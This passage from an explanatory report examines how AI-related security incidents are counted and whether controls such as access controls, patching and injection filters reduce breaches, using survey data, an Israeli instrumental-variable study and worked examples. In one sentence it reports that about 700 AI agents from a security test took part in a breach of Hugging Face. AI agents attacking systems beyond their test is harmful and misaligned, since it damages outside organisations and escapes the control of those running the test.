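The counts are somewhat uncertain because Huwyler describes them inconsistently. The description of the method gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures, but the results section gives the 2025 dates and lists misuse as the most common, with few cases of bias.

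Vendors' surveys mix the same categories. Check Point, which sells security products, found that more than half of companies had experienced an AI-related security incident, according to Help Net Security's *Companies built AI into core systems before figuring out how to govern*. The most common incidents were unapproved use of AI, phishing messages and deepfakes made with AI, and leaks of sensitive data through AI services. A company could have all three without anyone attacking its models. IBM counts attackers' use of AI separately and found it in one in four malicious breaches.

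Some incidents are hard to classify under any scheme. One is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, in which AI attacked a company that hosts models. According to the research organisation METR, about 700 AI agents from an OpenAI security test took part.

### Attacks that leave few records

Three biases make attacks on models look rarer than they are. The first is that model copying and poisoning leave few traces. Even the breaches that organisations did discover took an average of 183 days to identify, according to SecureWorld. IBM's study can't include breaches that the victims never found.

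Rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation require companies to report breaches of personal data. But if someone copies a company's fraud classifier and can't recover any customer's details from it, the company may not have to report the theft. Disclosing it voluntarily could embarrass the company and help other fraudsters.

Press coverage influences which incidents appear in the AI Incident Database. Journalists are much more likely to report a fake video of a head of government than eight false refunds at a shop. Huwyler acknowledges that bias and drift are probably under-reported because they often stay inside the organisation. Most attacks on a company's internal models are probably under-reported for the same reason.

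Other practices inflate the count. Researchers publish demonstrations because new attacks on models are interesting, and collections that include these demonstrations make such attacks look more common. A stolen password can also count as an "AI incident" simply because the company it was stolen from uses AI. Because some errors raise the count and others lower it, adding a fixed allowance for missing cases can't correct the published figures.

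An organisation can do better with its own records by measuring how much its staff miss. The retailer could have testers make 20 harmless false-refund attempts that succeed and 20 harmless break-ins, without warning the staff who watch for them. Then

estimated number of attacks = number noticed / share of tests noticed

Suppose staff notice five of the 20 test refunds and all 20 test break-ins. Over the year they also notice two false refunds and two break-ins that were not tests. The estimated totals are 2 / 0.25 = 8 false refunds, costing $40,000, and 2 / 1 = 2 break-ins, costing $160,000. The refunds would cost as much as the break-ins only if there were 32 of them, which would mean staff were missing 15 out of every 16. The retailer could therefore put ordinary security first with some confidence, even though its raw counts were misleading.

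The method works less well where staff have noticed nothing. Suppose the payments company has no record of poisoning, and its staff catch one in ten test batches of planted purchases. If 30 real poisonings had succeeded that year and staff had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each, the chance that they noticed none would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The company could be fairly sure there were fewer than 30, but it couldn't rule out five or ten. A careful fraudster is also likely to be harder to catch than a tester, which would widen the range.

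## Do organisations with more controls suffer fewer incidents?

Knowing whether organisations with more controls have fewer incidents would help the retailer judge which defences are worth their price. The most quoted evidence comes from IBM's 2026 breach study, in which 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls (rules about which people and programs may use a model and its data). The figure was 97% in the 2025 edition.

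The 92% figure alone does not show whether access controls work. If 92% of all organisations lacked them, those with an AI-related breach would be no more likely than others to lack them.

### From the 92% to a breach rate

Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) puts the 92% next to another of IBM's findings, that just 40% of organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. Baker Donelson gives the share with an AI-related breach as 21%. Together, the three figures give a breach rate for each group:

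without access controls: 0.21 × 0.92 / 0.60 ≈ 32%

with access controls: 0.21 × 0.08 / 0.40 ≈ 4%

| | Without access controls | With access controls | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations in the study | 361 | 241 | 602 |
| Organisations with an AI-related breach | 116 | 10 | 126 |
| Breach rate | 32% | 4% | 21% |

These numbers don't give a reliable comparison of breach rates because they come from two different questions. The 92% covers organisations that lacked *proper* access controls, while the 40% covers those that used any. A company with weak controls could belong to both groups. Combining the two figures anyway gives a rate of AI-related breaches nearly eight times as high for organisations without access controls. If only 15% of all the organisations had proper controls, the rates would be 23% without them and 11% with them, a twofold difference. If only 8% had proper controls,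 both rates would be 21%.

People often drop the word "proper" when they repeat the finding that 97% of affected organisations lacked proper AI access controls. IBM's 2025 announcement includes the word in its headline, but its text says that 97% had no AI access controls in place. Joos first says that the affected companies lacked access controls, then calls the controls inadequate. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal in this study. IBM's 2025 report puts the share of organisations without AI governance policies at 63%, and a few pages later puts the share without "governance policies or processes to mitigate AI risk" at 87%.

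People also judged their controls after the breach, and hindsight alone could produce the whole figure. Someone whose chatbot has just leaked customer records is unlikely to call its access controls proper. Suppose the controls make no difference, so that 40% of the 126 organisations with an AI-related breach, about 50, had them. If 40 of those 50 decided afterwards that their controls couldn't have been proper, 116 organisations (76 + 40), or 92%, would report lacking them.

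Another difficulty is that every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind. Suppose again that access controls do nothing, and that 2% of all companies have an AI-related breach each year. Suppose also that the companies with controls are mostly large ones that attract more attacks, so that 8% of them have a breach unconnected with AI, compared with 4% of the others. A researcher who sees only breached companies would find that 20% of breaches (2 in 10) were AI-related among companies with controls and 33% (2 in 6) among those without, so the useless controls would appear to work. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 32% and 4%, because companies with controls would need to have breaches unconnected with AI at about eleven times the rate of the others.

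IBM warns in its 2025 report that its sampling wasn't scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that nobody can determine how far unmeasured differences between organisations explain the results. The 4% is also based on only about ten organisations. Access controls may well prevent many AI-related breaches, since so many came through APIs and cloud settings, but IBM's figures are compatible with anything from a very large effect to none.

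### Defences bought after an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found more defences where there had been more incidents. They surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, before most companies used language models. About 17% said that someone had got around an AI-based system or process at their organisation. Only five people (3.6%) described an attack on a model. Three reported evasion, though two of them, who worked on self-driving vehicles, doubted that it was deliberate. Two reported poisoning. In one of these cases, workers labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them. The other incidents included data breaches and unauthorised cryptocurrency mining on company computers, and some descriptions were too vague to classify.

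None of an organisation's size, its industry or how long it had used models predicted whether it had encountered such an incident, but with only about two dozen incidents, the tests could easily have missed a real difference. Grosse and colleagues did find that people who had encountered an incident reported more defences, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response (p = 0.012). If there were no relationship, chance would produce one at least this strong about 12 times in 1,000.

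The likely explanation is that organisations add defences after an attack, not that documentation attracts attackers. This timing can make a useful control look harmful. Suppose 1,000 retailers run support assistants, and 200 of them have a refund cap at the start of the year. The cap halves the yearly chance of a serious loss from 20% to 10%.

1. During the year, 20 of the 200 retailers with a cap have a serious loss, and so do 160 of the 800 without one.
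2. Of those 160 retailers, 120 respond by adding a cap.
3. In December, a researcher asks every retailer whether it has a cap and whether it had a serious loss in the past 12 months.

| December survey | Cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| Retailers | 320 | 680 |
| Retailers with a serious loss | 140 | 40 |
| Share with a serious loss | 44% | 6% |

The retailers with a cap appear seven times as likely to have a serious loss, even though the cap halves the risk. Real organisations also seek more controls after an incident. More than half of those in IBM's 2026 study planned to buy AI security and governance tools after their breach.

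Organisations sometimes add defences before they are attacked. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, people who merely expected an attack also reported more defences. A company that buys better monitoring will also notice incidents that it used to miss. Both effects make controls look less effective than they are, while hindsight makes them look more effective, so nobody can say in advance which way a simple comparison will be wrong.

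### An estimate from Israeli firms

Researchers can reduce the problem by finding out whether the controls or the incidents came first. Gandal, Moore and colleagues describe two studies of American hospitals in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. In 2017, Angst and colleagues found that hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. An earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, from 2014, separated investments by date and found that hospitals that invested before a breach were less likely to suffer one later.

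Gandal and colleagues attempted something similar for most of Israel's private sector. They used a mandatory official survey from 2020–21, in which companies reported which of 20 security measures they had adopted and whether they had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. A simple comparison of 993 companies gave the familiar puzzling result. Each additional measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, after adjustment for size, industry and internet use.

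To avoid this problem, they used an instrumental variable, something that changes how many controls a company has but affects its incidents only through those controls. A lottery for free security software would be ideal. Winning would be unrelated to past attacks, so any difference in later incidents between winners and losers would be due to the software.

Israel held no such lottery, but its National Cyber Directorate published a guide of more than 140 pages on defending an organisation in June 2017. All 993 companies knew about the guide, and 384 said they had fully implemented it. Most of them had probably done so before the 12 months that the survey asked about, in which case an attack during those months couldn't have prompted them. The estimate takes three steps.

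1. Companies that had implemented the guide used an average of 15.8 measures, and the others used 14.7, a difference of 1.1.
2. Of the companies that had implemented it, 42% had an incident, compared with 49% of the others, a difference of −7 percentage points.
3. If the additional measures caused the whole difference in incidents, each one lowered the chance of an incident by about 7 / 1.1 ≈ 6.4 points.

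With adjustment for company characteristics, the result is 4.7 points per measure. The sign has reversed, from more incidents to fewer.

Gandal and colleagues also looked at six basic measures: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. For the companies most at risk, large ones with high revenue that sold online and used cloud services, having all six cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Increasing the number of measures from 13 to 18, out of 20, cut it from 81% to 58%.

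These estimates are imprecise. The standard error on the 4.7 points is 2.8, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points fewer incidents to 1 point more. The p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. It would fall just below the threshold in a one-sided test, which rules out in advance that controls could do harm.

The guide is also a weaker instrument than a lottery because companies chose whether to follow it. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and assume that vigilance affects incidents only through the measures a company adopts. But a vigilant company may also install updates sooner and configure its software more carefully, and a count of measures doesn't capture either. The estimate would then include those benefits and overstate the effect of each measure. Gandal and colleagues note that some companies followed the guide only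 after an attack, which would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. They expect their estimate to be too low, but it isn't clear which error is larger.

The survey counted attempted attacks that a security team had to deal with as well as successful ones. Only about one in ten of the companies with an incident reported any harm. In terms of the exposure formula, the result therefore mixes attempts with successes and leaves out the loss per success.

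### Which controls matter most

Gandal and colleagues counted measures without ranking them. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) tried to rank controls by reviewing 18 studies that compared them with outcomes at real organisations. Seven were academic and eleven came from industry, mostly from insurers and security companies. Woods and Seymour could not combine the results because the studies' methods differed too much, so they looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

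Reducing the attack surface, which is everything an outsider can reach, ranked first. This includes closing unused network ports, switching off unneeded features and simplifying systems. Fast patching ranked second. The insurer Coalition, for example, found that companies running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.

The insurance broker Marsh compared questionnaire answers with claims in 2023. Higher numbers in the table mean a larger reduction in claims.

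| Control | Effect in Marsh's 2023 comparison |
|---|---|
| Hardening, such as removing unneeded functions | 5.58 |
| Managing accounts with special privileges | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

The last row is surprising, since a Microsoft study in the same review found that multi-factor login cut the risk to an individual account by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently. Suppose a company has 500 accounts, and an attacker's chance of getting into each one in a year is 1% without multi-factor login and 0.01% with it. If every account has it, the chance of at least one break-in is about 5%. If 25 accounts lack it, the chance is about 26%, and higher still if attackers look for those 25. In either case, the company would probably answer "yes" when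 an insurer's questionnaire asked whether it used multi-factor login.

Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft account does. Marsh tested each control separately, so other differences between the companies may explain some of a control's apparent effect or lack of effect.

Two results suggest that such differences matter. Another study in the review found that 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor login doesn't help restore locked files, so the companies that had it were probably better prepared overall. IBM's 2025 report links quantum security tools to a breach cost about $197,000 below average, a slightly larger reduction than for employee training or identity management. These tools mainly protect data against future computers that could break today's encryption, so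 they can hardly have saved much money in 2024 breaches. The figure probably reflects the kind of company that buys them.

Company size also matters, sometimes more than security. In a study of web-hosting companies described by Woods and Seymour, the number of addresses and sites a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Some of the evidence that attack surface is the best predictor of incidents therefore shows only that bigger organisations have more of them, and a security team can't change its organisation's size.

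None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and many relied on external scans, which can't detect internal controls. Woods and Seymour still think the top two results deserve some trust, because they recur across studies and fit what engineers know about how break-ins happen. They also find it reassuring that the companies publishing these studies mostly recommended work that is hard to sell as a product.

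### Adoption and coverage

Marsh repeated its comparison in 2025 with data on thousands of organisations. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that incident response planning now ranked first among the controls. Organisations that held regular exercises and had a contract with a response company suffered fewer breaches. A response plan takes effect only after an attacker has got in, but Marsh thinks that exercises expose weaknesses, which teams then fix. Another possible explanation, as with the quantum tools, is that careful companies hold exercises and also avoid breaches for other reasons.

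Asking organisations whether they have a control is becoming less useful because nearly all of them now say yes. Between 2023 and 2025, the share with software that detects attacks on their devices rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with a deadline for patching critical flaws from 53% to 89%. Marsh found larger differences in how thoroughly organisations used their controls. Each additional 25% of devices with detection software was associated with a lower chance of a breach, and training worked better when the exercises were realistic than when they were merely frequent.

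Woods and Seymour likewise conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. This limits what the Israeli survey's count of measures can show, since companies with partial and complete coverage of two-factor login would both be counted as having it.

### Whether the findings apply to AI

All these results concern ordinary cyberattacks. How well they apply to attacks on AI systems depends on whether the controls work the same way against those attacks.

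| Control | Where the evidence should carry over | Where it probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the attack surface | Model servers, APIs and forgotten assistants that outsiders can reach | A public assistant, which has to read strangers' messages |
| Fast patching | The ordinary software around a model | Prompt injection and evasion, which no patch removes |
| Multi-factor login | Staff who can edit training data or raise the refund cap | Programs that log in with keys, and customers who log in and then attack |
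| Monitoring | Stolen passwords and unusual downloads | Poisoned records and false refunds that look normal |
| Incident response planning | Switching off refunds and restoring documents | Attacks that nobody notices |

Reducing the attack surface carries over best to AI systems. An assistant that nobody uses can still leak data or issue refunds, and switching it off removes that danger whatever method an attacker would have used. If the support assistant never needs to change delivery addresses, removing its tool for doing so is also a form of hardening. But Marsh's figure of 5.58 came from hardening ordinary systems, and nobody has measured an equivalent for AI tools.

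The evidence on patching applies to only part of an AI system. Replacing a model with a newer version resembles patching because the newer one often resists injection better, but the replacement only changes how likely an injection is to succeed, while a software patch closes a specific flaw. For components like LiteLLM, updating very quickly also risks installing a malicious release.

If the six basic measures cut the retailer's successful break-ins in the same proportion as the Israeli estimate for incidents at the riskiest companies, from 80 to 42, its yearly loss from break-ins would fall from $160,000 to $84,000. The $40,000 loss from prompt injection would stay the same, so the total would fall by 38%. The retailer should expect a smaller saving, because it may be less exposed than those companies and probably has some of the measures already. The payments company would get similar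 protection for its training database, but none against a fraudster who alters his purchases.

The review ranks no control that protects the model itself, and it does not cover training data checks, adversarial training, injection filters or designs like CaMeL. The evidence for these methods comes from laboratory tests and proofs. For controls specific to AI, IBM's figure on AI access controls is the closest to field evidence.

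### Data that would settle the question

Insurers are in the best position to collect better data because they ask companies about their security before a policy starts and find out later which ones make a claim. Their records therefore describe each company's security before any incident, and they include companies that had no incident. An insurer could add questions about which AI systems a company runs, what each can do without approval, and who can reach its data. For each claim, it would also have to record whether AI was the target or the attacker's way in.

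A single insurer might not have enough claims to show whether a control works. Woods and Seymour cite a claims frequency of 0.12% from the insurer At-Bay. At that rate, 100,000 policies would produce 120 claims a year. If a fifth of those involved AI, there would be 24. If half the policyholders had a certain control and it halved their AI-related claims, the expected split would be 16 claims without the control and 8 with it. But even if the control had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time. With 500,000 policies, the expected split would be 80 to 40, which would almost never occur by chance. Insurers would therefore have to pool their data or wait several years. Claims data would also miss small losses, such as the retailer's $5,000 refunds, if they fall below the policy's deductible.

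Incident reports could cover smaller losses, but calculating incident rates also requires knowing how many companies have each control and how many don't. If a database shows that 30 companies without a refund cap lost money to false refunds, the rate is 75% if 40 companies had no cap, but 0.1% if 30,000 had none. Woods and Seymour see an opportunity in a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, if the government publishes cleaned-up data from the reports. A compulsory national survey like Israel's could supply the missing company counts. It could also reduce the problem of reverse causation with little extra effort by asking in which month each control was introduced and each incident occurred.

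The best evidence would come from adding a control to similar systems in random order. Suppose a retail group runs 40 support assistants in different countries and wants to give them all a new injection filter. It adds the filter to ten assistants each quarter, chosen by lot. Without the filter, each assistant normally pays two false refunds a quarter, and the filter halves that. In the third quarter, holiday shopping doubles the number of attacks on every assistant.

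| Quarter | Assistants with the filter | False refunds per filtered assistant | False refunds per unfiltered assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | No assistants left to compare |

Comparing the two groups of assistants within each quarter gives the right answer because the holiday rush affects both. A manager who compared only the first and third quarters for the filtered assistants would wrongly conclude that the filter had stopped working. Managers may accept this design more readily than a trial that leaves half the assistants unprotected for a year, because every assistant eventually gets the filter.

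Companies that sell AI assistants could run the same test on a much larger scale. A supplier with 5,000 business customers could switch on a new safeguard for a random 500 of them each week and count confirmed losses among customers with and without it. It would have to watch for attackers moving from protected customers to unprotected ones. That would make the safeguard look better than it is, because attackers would have nowhere to move once every customer had it. The supplier could check by comparing total losses across all 5,000 customers before and after the change. If the protected customers lost less but the total stayed the same, the attacks would mostly have moved to unprotected customers.
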